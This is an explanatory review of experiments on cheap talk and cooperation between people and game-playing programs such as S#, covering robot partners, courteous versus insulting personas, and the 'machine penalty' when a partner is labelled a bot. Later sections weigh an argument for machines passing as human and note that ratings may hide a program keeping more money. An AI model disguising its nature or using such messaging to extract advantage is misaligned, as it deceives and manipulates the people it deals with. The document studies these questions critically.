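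In the first experiment, nobody could talk. In the second, some people talked freely with each other and others played with the program, which spoke through a small humanoid robot. With half of its human partners, the robot only commented on what had happened, with praise, insults and remarks on what the partner should have done. With the other half, it also announced plans, promises and threats. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 12, that had reached the best cooperative outcome after 50 rounds. Oudah and colleagues counted some pairs as halves.

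| | Maze game | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Two people, talking | 12 | 7 |
| Person and program, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person and program, comments only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Person and program, comments and plans | 9.5 | 9 |

The program's payoffs in the last ten rounds were clearly higher when it commented and announced plans than when it was silent. Comments alone made no detectable difference. People rated the robot more intelligent when it announced plans than when it only commented.

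The comparison with silence is flawed because participants in the silent games did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, while the others had a robot in front of them. The comparison between the two talking robots avoids this problem and favors plans. But each group had only 12 people, so the difference between 5.5 and 9.5 could easily have arisen by chance. The larger difference in the Block Game is more convincing, though the two games are not independent tests because the same people played both.

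Plans did not always lead to equal shares. Three of the 12 people who played the Block Game with the planning robot ended up in an arrangement where one player always took the better set. The robot also could not take account of anything its partner said, an ability that S# added.

### Two-way talk

In the last study in *Cooperating with machines*, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, which rewards players for taking turns. Some played with S# and others with a person, through a computer interface that hid the partner's identity. When talk was allowed, each player could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Together with the 58 people in the first study and the 96 in the robot experiments, a total of 220 participants played 472 games.

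Without talk, pairs of people did not cooperate often, and neither did people paired with S#. With talk, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair and took fewer rounds to establish. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without talk as the other pairs did with it, and when they could send messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

The doubling is the combined effect of several changes, because allowing talk let both S# and the person send messages and respond to each other's. The program's own messages can be enough to increase cooperation, since the 2015 robot ignored everything people said and still cooperated with them more often when it announced plans. But the 2018 experiment can't show how much S#'s responses to the person added.

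S# achieved this result with rather hostile messages. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, sorts the 19 available phrases into five groups. S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. But it also sent clear plans and followed them with consistent actions, so it may have succeeded despite its tone. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues later varied the wording to test this.

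People who could exchange messages with their partner rated S# and human partners about equally on intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. They also judged S# to be human about as often as they judged real people to be human. Crandall and colleagues conclude from such results that S# used cheap talk as effectively as people did.

This is better read as rough parity within the experiment than as equality in general, for two reasons. First, people could choose only from the phrases written for the program. In the earlier experiments between people, free chat raised cooperation much more than narrow forms of text did, so the people here probably communicated much less effectively than they could have. Second, the experiment was too small to rule out sizable differences. Crandall and colleagues used 36 pairings of each kind to analyze how quickly players began to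 cooperate. With two groups of 36, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. It would often miss a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which is Balliet's estimate of the whole effect of written messages between people.

### What honesty and loyalty would have added

Crandall and colleagues attribute S# pairs' lead over human pairs to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation had been established, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs. A sizable share also broke some of the commitments they made in their messages. S# typically did neither. It tended to stay with a cooperative plan that met its aspiration level, and its commitments came from the strategy it was already following.

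To estimate how much these habits reduced cooperation, Crandall and colleagues recalculated the results for human pairs under two assumptions, leaving all other behavior unchanged. Loyalty means that nobody departs from mutual cooperation once it is established, and honesty means that everyone keeps their verbal commitments. Under both assumptions together, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

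The estimate is a plausible account of where cooperation was lost, but it is not a forecast of what more honest people would do, because it leaves out two effects. If everyone kept their word, players would probably trust messages more and make more proposals, which could raise cooperation further. But some players may cooperate only because they know they can back out later, and they might make fewer commitments if they had to keep them all.

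It also offers little evidence about why people broke their commitments. In Arechar and colleagues' games, most lies had an obvious purpose, because players who defected claimed to have cooperated. Here, people rarely gained by departing from established cooperation. Some may have misjudged how their partner would react, and others may have wanted to see what would happen.

### When the robot took the larger share

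People and machines can cooperate more without dividing the gains equally. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) had 45 people play 15 rounds of the block-sharing game for money against an industrial robot that used S#. In every group, people could speak to the robot using set phrases, and the robot took account of their proposals. The groups differed in whether the robot announced its strategy and whether it showed what the researchers called a personal touch, with facial expressions and remarks about its feelings.

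When the robot gave none of these signals, people cooperated with it in only about 25% of rounds, so letting people make proposals was not enough to produce high cooperation. Eight people in this group proposed taking turns with the squares, but only three established turn-taking, and several fought repeatedly with the robot. Cooperation was more than twice as high in each of the other groups, including the one where the robot showed only the personal touch. That fits poorly with the 2015 result that comments alone made little difference, but both experiments, with about 11 people in each group, are too small to settle the question.

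Announcing its strategy made both the robot and its partner better off:

| Average earnings per round | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot did not announce its strategy | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| Robot announced its strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 |

The person gained $0.30 a round and the robot $0.28, so the talk increased their joint earnings but hardly changed the gap between them. In 12 of the 22 games in which the robot could announce its strategy, it proposed that it should always take the squares, making this proposal 32 times in all. People made the corresponding demand in only four of those games.

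The aspiration level explains this behavior. It starts above what S# would earn from the safe arrangement, in which both players collect mixed blocks, so S# mostly tries to take the squares every time or to take turns with them. In a separate experiment by Whiting and colleagues, pairs of people who could not talk usually settled on the safe arrangement and never managed to take turns with the squares. When someone who plays this way meets a silent S#, the person tries for the safe arrangement while S# tries for the squares, and both often lose money before the aspiration level drops far enough for S# to accept mixed blocks.

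Whiting and colleagues checked whether people were just reacting to the robot. They had ten more participants play in silence with a human partner who seemed ordinary but secretly picked the blocks that S# chose. The games went much as they had with the silent robot. There were significantly more fights than between two ordinary players, and participants earned only about half as much as they would have with an ordinary partner. S#'s strategy seems to have caused most of the fights and lost earnings, though ten people are too few to rule out a smaller effect of the robot itself.

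People who could talk with each other earned $1.08 a round, compared with $0.76 for people whose robot partner announced its strategy. The conditions also differed in other ways, since human pairs could say whatever they liked and people who played with the robot always picked first. Still, a person could gain a good deal from the robot's messages and earn less than people who could talk with a human partner.

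### How far five games can carry the claim

The experiments give fairly good support to the claim that S# and its early version cooperate more with people when they can announce their plans. The effect was statistically detectable each time, with a text interface and with two robots. It also agrees with the evidence on talk between people.

People played with the talking program in only five games, but Crandall and colleagues chose those games to represent different classes. They say they have some confidence that the results will generalize because S++ did well with other algorithms in every class of two-action game.

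Their own first study weakens the argument from the simulations. S++ beat nearly every rival in games with other algorithms and cooperated quickly with copies of itself, yet it rarely achieved mutual cooperation with people. Because success with algorithms was a poor predictor of success with people in that study, it can't replace tests with people in the remaining games. Similarly, in the later results with disguised partners, S# pairs often found the most profitable arrangement without exchanging messages, but the same strategy led to conflict when one of the players was human.

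The samples are narrow too. The 220 participants include groups of only a dozen people in the robot experiments, and the participants in the first study and the 2015 experiments came from a single university community. Crandall also co-authored all the studies of S++ and S# described here. Tests by independent groups with more varied participants would add more than another small study of the same kind, though none of this suggests that the results are wrong.

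All five games had two players who knew the payoffs and could see exactly what the other had done. Crandall and colleagues list games with more players, hidden information or changing payoffs as open problems. Hidden information could be an especially difficult problem for S# as currently designed. When signals are unreliable, as in Dvorak and Fehrler's games, a program that treated every bad signal as a betrayal would insult and punish partners who had kept to the plan.

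## Praise, insult, plain fact or silence: which messages win cooperation

S# got people to cooperate while sending more threats and insults than people did. In a 2018 study, Oudah and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much the wording mattered. In the first, they gave both S# and a more lenient algorithm four different ways of talking.

### Influencing people and winning friends

Oudah and colleagues judge an algorithm by whether it influences people and whether it wins friends, with two measures for each. The measures of influence are:

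- **Partner cooperation:** the share of rounds in which the person chose the action that paid the algorithm most, given what the algorithm did.
- **Material payoff:** the algorithm's average points per round.

The measures of friendship come from questionnaires:

- **Attraction Index:** a score from 0 to 2. A partner gets one point if the person would like to play with it again, and another if the person names it as their favorite of the four partners they met.
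- **Character Index:** the average of eight ratings on a five-point scale. High ratings for likable, intelligent, cooperative, trustworthy and forgiving raise the score, while high ratings for selfish, vengeful and bullying lower it.

Partner cooperation is different from mutual cooperation because it includes people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while the program defects, and people who yield in Chicken while the program stands firm. A program that exploited its partner this way in every round would therefore get a perfect score. None of the four measures includes what the person earned, although Oudah and colleagues report that separately.

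### A firm algorithm and a lenient one

The lenient algorithm, EEE#, has the same strategies as S# and turns them into speech in the same way. But S# chooses only from strategies that could meet its aspiration level, whereas EEE# usually picks the one with the best estimated payoff so far and sometimes picks at random. The chance of a random pick is 3/(10 + τ), where τ is the number of rounds already played, so it falls from 30% at the start to 10% after 20 rounds. EEE# keeps each chosen strategy for three rounds.

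The two algorithms also treat proposals differently. When a person proposes a plan, EEE# re-estimates the value of every strategy that fits it:

new estimate = w × (value of the proposal) + (1 − w) × (old estimate), with w = 1/(1 + κ/9).

Here κ is the number of rounds EEE# has already followed that strategy. If it has never tried the strategy, it relies only on the proposal. After following it for nine rounds, it gives the proposal and the old estimate equal weight.

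Suppose a person opens the prisoner's dilemma by proposing to exploit the program every other round and cooperate in between. The plan would give the program an average of 30 points a round and the person 80. EEE# would normally accept, because it assigns every untried strategy a value of 20, the payoff it can guarantee itself, and 30 is higher. S# would ignore the proposal as long as its aspiration level was above 30.

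In the experiment, when a person exploited the agent in one round, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time and EEE# 27% of the time.

### Four answers to a betrayal

Oudah and colleagues call each way of talking a persona. They based the courteous one on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose advice is to give sincere praise and never criticize. The other three are named after film characters. Spock states facts without emotion. Biff belittles its partner and takes credit for whatever goes well. Thumper, named after the rabbit in *Bambi* who learns to keep quiet if he has nothing nice to say, never speaks.

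The personas are easiest to compare after a betrayal. These are some of the phrases the program could send:

| Event | Carnegie | Spock | Biff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner defects | "understandable, but it won't help u" | "that was not what I expected" | "seriously? u are a LOSER" |
| A punishment is coming | "a small penalty for u starting in the next round" | "I will punish u for this" | "now u will suffer" |
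| The program has punished | "I'm really sorry I had to do that" | "I punished u" | "in your face" |
| The program forgives | "let's move on" | "I am done punishing u" | "u r lucky I'm merciful" |

With the Thumper persona, the program stayed silent during the same events. It still understood the person's proposals and could act on them.

The three talking personas proposed plans in identical words, but they differed in more than tone. Biff and the plain-fact persona, Spock, both threatened to punish anyone who didn't follow the plan, while Carnegie said that both players would benefit from agreeing. When turning down a proposal, Carnegie and Biff indicated whether the reason was distrust of the person or an unfair proposal, but Spock gave no reason.

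### Insults worked better than silence

In the first experiment, 96 volunteers at the Masdar Institute each played four games of 50 rounds. Half played only against S# and half only against EEE#. Everyone met a different persona in each game, and Oudah and colleagues balanced the order across participants. They told participants that a partner might be a person or a robot. Participants could choose proposals from a list and write other messages, and they heard their partner's messages in a computerized voice. Most earned between $15 and $25, depending on their points.

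Three of the games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. The fourth, called Endless, has no stable outcome in a single round. If both players cooperate, the person gets 67 points and the program gets 100. The person can then get 100 by defecting, which leaves the program with nothing. The program then does better by switching to its other action. Once it switches, the person does better by cooperating again, and the program then gains by switching back.

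People cooperated more with each of the three talking personas than with the silent program, and each persona also earned more (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Unlike in the earlier S# experiment, the silent program could still respond to proposals, so the personas' messages must have made the difference.

The gap may understate the effect of speaking. Under the rule Oudah and colleagues give, the program becomes 10 percentage points less likely to speak each time a person fails to follow a proposal, up to the ninth time. The talking personas therefore became more like the silent one in games that went badly.

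Biff proposed the same plans as the other talking personas, so comparing Biff with the silent persona tests plans and insults together and can't show that insults themselves persuade people. The insults did make people think less of Biff, who scored lower on the Character Index than Carnegie or Spock and, when the algorithm was EEE#, lower than the silent persona too. On the Attraction Index, however, it was the silent persona that scored below Carnegie and Spock.

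The courteous and plain-fact personas did not differ detectably on any of the four measures. This is surprising, because one apologized for punishing people and the other only told them that it had. But with 96 people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the effect Balliet found for written messages, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit from courtesy.

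### Firmness needs an explanation

People cooperated more with S# than with EEE# when the algorithms sent Carnegie's or Spock's messages, but more with EEE# when the algorithms were silent. With Biff's insults, people also cooperated more with S#, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Mutual cooperation followed the same pattern. It was more common with S# than with EEE# under all three talking personas, but less common with S# in silence. Of all the combinations, silent S# also had the most rounds in which the players neither cooperated nor settled on an arrangement that favored one of them.

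A likely reason is that people can't easily tell a limited punishment from a hostile strategy. Someone who defects once against S# in the prisoner's dilemma may face several rounds of defection. If S# announces a penalty and later says it is over, the person knows what caused it and how to end it. Without those messages, the same moves look much like those of a partner who always defects, and the person has little reason to try cooperating again. EEE# needs less explanation because it retaliates less often.

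Because EEE# wasn't firm, people often got away with exploiting it, whatever it said to them. They also thought EEE# was less intelligent than S# when both used Biff's insults. Oudah and colleagues don't explain this, but a partner that calls someone a traitor and then lets them profit again may well look foolish.

### Earning less without thinking less of the partner

People earned more with EEE# than with S# under every persona (p < 0.001). But when the program used Carnegie's courteous messages or Spock's factual ones, the two algorithms did not differ significantly on the Attraction Index or the Character Index. With these messages, S# kept more of the money and apparently lost no goodwill.

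This matters for manipulation because a company might use people's ratings to check whether its program treats them well. If people rate a firm program and a generous one alike, the ratings can't show that one leaves people with less money. A program designed to maximize its own payoff and its ratings, which the four measures reward, would not directly take people's earnings into account.

The result is weaker than it looks because nobody played against both algorithms. People who played only against S# didn't know that a more generous partner was possible, and might have rated S# lower after playing against EEE#. The experiment shows that people didn't penalize S# for being firmer when they had no basis for comparison. Most people who deal with a single company's program have no basis for comparison either.

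The Attraction Index cannot show whether people preferred S# or EEE# overall. Each person chose one favorite from four partners that all used the same algorithm, so both algorithms received the same total number of favorite votes by design. Only people's answers about playing again could show an overall preference.

The samples are also too small to rule out a real difference. For any one persona, the study compares 48 people who met S# with 48 who met EEE#, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Averaged over all personas, the Character Index favored EEE#, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

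In the separate ratings, people judged S# more selfish, more vengeful, less cooperative and less likable than EEE# across all personas. The differences in cooperativeness and likability were clearest when the program was silent, so good explanations may have reduced them. Oudah and colleagues found no sign that the gaps in selfishness and vengefulness depended on the persona, so courtesy doesn't seem to have hidden the firmness of S#. People may have decided that a firm partner was still a good one.

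People earned more with EEE# than with S#, and much of the extra money came from exploiting EEE#, since outcomes that favored the person were more common with it. Losing the chance to exploit a partner is different from being exploited. When S# could talk, it reached mutual cooperation more often than EEE# did, mostly by saying what it was about to do and then doing it. A person can therefore earn less without being manipulated, and can be satisfied with a partner that costs them money, so neither earnings nor ratings alone can show whether manipulation occurred. Whether an apology from a program is itself deceptive is a separate question.

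### Courtesy without plans

The first experiment could not show whether kind words alone are enough to win cooperation, because every persona that spoke also proposed plans. For the second, Oudah and colleagues recruited 48 people at Brigham Young University in Utah. Each played the same four games, this time against a version of S#. One version was the full one, with Carnegie's messages. Of the three that could not propose plans, one sent courteous messages, one sent insults and one stayed silent.

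The full version got more cooperation, higher payoffs and a better Character Index than each of the other three (p ≤ 0.001 in every case). According to the main paper, it also scored higher on the Attraction Index, but the supplement shows a significant difference only from the insulting version. People also said they understood the full version's intentions better.

Courtesy without plans did no better than silence on any of the four measures. Insults without plans were not detectably more influential than silence either, which supports the view that Biff succeeded in the first experiment because of its proposals. Tone still affected how people judged their partner, as the courteous and silent versions both had a much better Character Index than the insulting one.

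Oudah and colleagues conclude that the ability to communicate plans accounted for much of the full version's success. But besides lacking that ability, the three reduced versions couldn't understand the person's proposals, accept or reject them, or warn of a coming punishment. The full version may have done better because it could communicate plans, because it could understand the person's proposals, or both.

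Being unable to listen may have harmed the courteous version in particular. It opened each game by suggesting that the players cooperate and asking what the person thought they should do, then ignored the answer. A person who answered in earnest and got no response could reasonably have concluded that the friendliness was insincere, whereas a silent partner had never invited a reply.

The courteous version could also propose a general course of action without naming any moves, as in "let's cooperate so we don't hurt each other". People can easily work out what this means in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Alternator Game they would still have to agree on who goes first. The experiment therefore compares specific plans with vague appeals as much as it compares plans with pure courtesy.

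Courtesy and silence may have had different effects even though the experiment detected no difference. With 48 people, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a smaller chance of detecting smaller ones. The safest reading is that specific plans, together with the ability to discuss them, had a large effect, while the effect of courtesy alone was too small or too variable for this experiment to detect.

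### Separating speaking from listening

Other experiments by the same group help to separate speaking from listening, because they combined the two in different ways:

| Experiment | Could the program take up proposals? | Comparison | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oudah and colleagues, 2015 robot | No | Comments with plans against comments alone | Higher with plans, most clearly in the Block Game |
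| Oudah and colleagues, 2018, first experiment | Yes | Messages with plans against silence | Higher with messages |
| Oudah and colleagues, 2018, second experiment | No | Courtesy without plans against silence | No detectable difference |
| Whiting and colleagues, 2020 robot | Yes | Expressions and remarks about feelings against silence | Higher with expressions and remarks |

Announcing plans helped whether or not the program could listen. This is the best evidence that the plans themselves matter, and that the second experiment's result isn't just due to the program being unable to listen.

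Social messages have less consistent effects, since a personal touch alone raised cooperation with the robot in Whiting and colleagues' study. A friendly partner may encourage people to persist with their own proposals, which helps only if the partner can take them up. Of the 28 people who discussed taking turns with a robot that announced its strategy, showed a personal touch or did both, 23 eventually managed to take turns, compared with three of eight when the robot gave no signals.

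That explanation is still a guess, because the robot had a face that followed people's movements, while the 2018 program had only a computerized voice. A better test would use one program and one game, and separately vary whether the program announces plans, understands proposals and is friendly.

### Replications and newer programs

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of the four personas. The closest related experiment, *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), separates tone from behavior more cleanly. A humanoid robot played 35 rounds of a competitive game against each participant and made either encouraging or discouraging comments. It played the optimal strategy in both conditions, regardless of what the person did, so any difference in how people played had to come from the comments. The comments did affect people's play,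 but because the game was competitive, this doesn't show whether encouragement would make people more cooperative in a social dilemma.

Later work at Brigham Young University has moved away from fixed lists of phrases. *Language Learning Using Models of Intentionality in Repeated Games with Cheap Talk* (Skaggs, 2022) describes Llumi, a program that learns from data what to say. Ordinary language models of the time took only earlier text as input, but in a repeated game the right message also depends on what the players have just done and what they seem to intend. Llumi combines a language model with models of those intentions. In a user study, its messages fitted the context, though imperfectly, even in games it had not been trained on. Such a program could vary its tone far more than the four personas did, but it loses a safeguard of S#, whose designers wrote every phrase to match a particular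 event in the algorithm.

Using a newer language model, Anwar and Georgalos reach a conclusion much like that of the 2018 study. They report that people's cooperation with the model did not require emotional language or cues that made it seem human. However, they did not compare communication styles, so their result leaves open whether warmth would have increased cooperation further. They suggest that future experiments use prompts that make the model more social or emotional.

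## Telling people that their partner is a machine

Most people who played with S# on a computer did not know that their partner was a program. Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, and in the experiments with the four personas, they told participants only that a partner might be a robot. They also seated people out of each other's sight and forbade them to reveal their own identity or find out their partner's. Participants knew for certain that their partner was a machine only in the experiments with physical robots.

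The finding that S# gets as much cooperation as a person does therefore comes from games in which people were unsure whether their partner was a person or a machine. Outside the laboratory, they may know. In 2018, Google presented Duplex, a voice assistant that booked tables and appointments by phone and said "um" and "ah" like a human caller. Critics called it deceitful and demanded that such systems identify themselves as machines at the start of a conversation. This disclosure could make people less willing to cooperate with them.

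### One partner, two labels

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured this loss. The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds, either with another participant or with S++, the silent version of S#. The researchers told each participant that the partner was a person or a bot, and about half the time this was false. This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

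People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with human partners. The bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The paper shows the four groups as curves over the 50 rounds, without an average for each. If the label cost ten points with both kinds of partner, the overall rates and the group sizes imply roughly these averages:

| | Told the partner was a person | Told the partner was a bot |
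|---|---|---|
| **Partner was a person** | 46% (170 people) | 36% (180 people) |
| **Partner was S++** | 51% (160 people) | 41% (188 people) |

A disguised program thus got more cooperation than an acknowledged person, and an acknowledged program got less.

Labeling the partner as a human or a machine made no detectable difference in the first round. In the second, the odds that a participant cooperated were about 1.6 times as high if they thought the partner was human, whatever the partner had just done. This gap lasted through all 50 rounds with no sign of narrowing. The advantage of actually having S++ as a partner appeared more slowly, as cooperation between people declined while cooperation with S++ held steady. Because of that decline, by the end participants who knew their partner was a program cooperated about as much as those who knew their partner was a person.

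Part of the ten-point penalty may come from how S++ adjusted to people's early distrust. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The penalty might have been smaller with a program that kept offering cooperation.

### People expect cooperation but return less of it

As Anwar and Georgalos recount, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty. People may defect to protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish. Or they may expect a machine to cooperate but feel freer to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) designed nine experiments to tell these explanations apart.

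In the first four, participants played a single round with an anonymous person or an AI and predicted what their partner would do. The AI's choices copied how people had played the same game. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or continue. If the first player continues, the second chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first.

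| Game and role | Expected a person / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant. The largest difference in behavior is in the second row. Those players already knew that their partner had trusted them, and they could gain 30 points by betraying it. First players in the Trust game could not exploit anyone, and they trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person.

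The Stag Hunt tests whether people want to beat a machine for its own sake. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. Few people did this, and the small difference between partners was not significant. People therefore apparently exploited the AI for the money rather than to beat it.

The evidence is stronger for some games than for others. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-tailed test, the results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would just miss significance (p ≈ 0.055 and 0.051). The Trust result is so large that the choice of test doesn't matter. It also held up in replications that described the AI differently, while the effect in Chicken became weaker.

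The ninth experiment used a new game in which the second player can do the first a favor that cannot earn the second player anything extra. The first player then chooses whether to give each player $1 or keep $2 and leave the partner nothing. Among first players who had received the favor, 43% shared equally when the partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI. People who kept everything also felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

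If Charness and Dufwenberg are right that guilt makes people keep promises, less guilt should weaken promises too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite an experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Miller (1996) in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. Someone who agrees to a plan may therefore be less likely to follow it when their partner is a program than when their partner is a person.

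People may also reason less about a machine partner's thoughts and intentions (mentalizing). Anwar and Georgalos cite Chugunova and Sele's (2022) review of 138 papers, which found weaker emotional responses to machines, less mentalizing and less cooperation. The reduced mentalizing matters more in a repeated game, where a player has to consider how the partner will react.

People may cooperate less when told that their partner is a machine because they think they can't influence its choices. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people played a prisoner's dilemma for about 50 rounds and cooperated more with a human partner than with a computer. In interviews afterward, some said they could influence the person's decisions but not the computer's, which they thought were random. The computer actually played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds. If a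 partner's choices really didn't depend on one's own, defecting would be best in every round, as it is in a single-round game.

So people may expect a machine to be cooperative and still expect it to be unresponsive. Karpus and colleagues chose single-round games to exclude such considerations, so their results can't show how much such expectations matter in longer games. The 2019 experiment doesn't settle this either. It detected no first-round penalty, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect almost as large as the one in the second round.

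### Who receives the machine's earnings

A program has no use for money, so exploiting it may seem to harm nobody. By 2023, more than 160 studies had reported on people's cooperation with machines, but they differed greatly in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people that varied what participants were told about who would receive the machine's earnings. Participants cared substantially more about the machine's payoff, and returned its favors more, when they knew that a person would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. When they had no information, they showed little concern for the machine.

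Part of the machine penalty in other studies may be a reasonable response to a partner that cannot lose anything. If nobody receives the program's points, a person who takes them hurts no one else, though they may hurt themselves by provoking retaliation.

However, the penalty can remain even when a human benefits. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered online experiment with 3,552 participants, who played games in which a language model's involvement had consequences for another person. People became less fair, less trusting and less trustworthy, and they cooperated and coordinated less. Another person could lose money in these games, so the lack of a victim can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have resented the other person's use of a machine, or felt less obliged to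 a person who had not made the decision.

Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. These participants still exploited it in the Trust game. A company's customer-service program is closer to this case than to an AI with a named individual behind it, so telling customers that the company profits may not do much to reduce exploitation.

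Anwar and Georgalos also list an experiment by Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels (2025) among those in which cooperation fell when participants knew they faced an AI. The effect has thus appeared with both older algorithms and language models. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found a related result outside social dilemmas. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 492 people took part in a text exchange based on a procedure for making strangers feel close. In emotionally engaging exchanges, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when they thought the AI was human. This resembles the pattern in the 2019 experiment, though feeling close to someone is different from giving up money for them.

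### The case for hiding the machine

If a disguised program gets people to cooperate more, and both sides earn more as a result, honesty about its nature seems to leave everyone poorer. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this possibility seriously without endorsing concealment. The argument has five premises:

1. A program that people take for a person gets more cooperation than a real person does.
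2. Disclosure removes this advantage.
3. People earn more when they cooperate more.
4. No honest measure restores the lost cooperation.
5. People would accept being deceived in return for the gain.

The first premise holds for S++ in the 2019 experiment, but not in every game. In the block-sharing game, S#'s strategy still led to fights and low earnings when Whiting and colleagues disguised it as a person.

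The second premise is well supported for games in which the players can't talk. It is less certain when they can, since Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty once people could chat with a language model.

In support of the third premise, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report that participants who cooperated more also earned more, both with people (r = 0.52) and with bots (r = 0.58). But cooperation pays only if the partner returns it, and some participants may have cooperated a lot because their games were going well. The correlation makes it likely that the label cost people money, but a better test would compare the earnings of participants who knew their partner was a bot with the earnings of those who did not. The finding also can't be extended to other programs, because a program that was better at exploiting people would gain from hiding that it is a machine, while its partners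 would lose money.

The fourth premise is based on a single test. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that data suggested people did better if they treated the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had received no such advice. But one sentence before the game is a weak remedy, because it gave people a general claim about data they had not seen and no information about how this particular bot would respond to them. The researchers suggest testing fuller descriptions, for instance of the bot's ability to learn and its tendency to cooperate.

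### Consent and the risk of discovery

The fifth premise raises the problem of consent. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machines must decide whether machines may pass as human, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a program can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain situations.

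The researchers compare such a policy to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen so that the jury cannot favor men. The jury knows less about the candidates but chooses better musicians. The researchers also note that the screen protects candidates from unfair treatment, but nobody owes fairness to a machine. Efficiency is therefore the only argument for the disguise, and it may conflict with respect for the person deceived. The jurors also know that the screen hides something from them, whereas a person who believes a false label does not know that anything is missing.

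A policy closer to the blind audition would tell people that their partner may be a person or a machine, which might preserve much of the cooperation. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues behaved as usual when they were unsure whether an AI was making the decision. The persona experiments gave participants the same kind of notice.

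Leaving people unsure whether their partner is a machine can also do harm. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human may start to exploit humans more too. The 2019 experiment gives this warning some support, because participants cooperated less with real people whom they believed to be bots. If machines often passed as human, people would have grounds to suspect every anonymous partner, and honest human partners would bear some of the harm. Passing as human would also work less well as it became more common.

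Discovery could damage trust more directly. Suppose a disguise raises cooperation by ten points while it lasts, but a person who sees through it cooperates 30 points less than if the program had been honest. The disguise then increases average cooperation only if fewer than one person in four discovers it. The ten points are the 2019 experiment's estimate, but the 30 are an assumption. The experiment compared labels that people believed, and the researchers excluded pairs in which someone later misremembered the label, so the estimate leaves out any reaction to discovering a disguise. In a long business relationship, where discovery is more likely and there is more cooperation to lose, that reaction could determine whether concealment increases cooperation at all.

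Knowing whether a partner is a machine may also matter to people in ways that points don't measure. Nature Middle East (2019) reported the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's response to the experiment. He favors a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He argues that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and that developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook. On this view, someone who earned more from a disguised program might still have missed those benefits. Legal duties to disclose may rule out the disguise in any case.

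### Reducing the penalty without a disguise

If people cooperate less with a machine because they can exploit it safely, designers can reduce this effect by making exploitation unprofitable. Karpus and colleagues conclude from their results that publicly assuring people that AI will always be benevolent could encourage them to take advantage of it. A program like S#, which announces a limited punishment and carries it out, gives no such assurance.

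In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged two rounds of messages with that partner before choosing whether to cooperate. They knew whether each partner was a person or a machine. People cooperated about as much with language models instructed to act fairly as with other people, but less with models that were selfish or consistently cooperative. The lower cooperation with consistently cooperative models offers some support for the exploitation account.

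Unlike in the 2019 design, the fair models and the human partners may have behaved differently, so equal cooperation doesn't prove that the label had no effect. A model that behaved better than people do could have offset a penalty from the label. This matters less for someone choosing between disclosure and disguise, because there is little need to disguise a program that gets as much cooperation as a person even when people know it is a machine.

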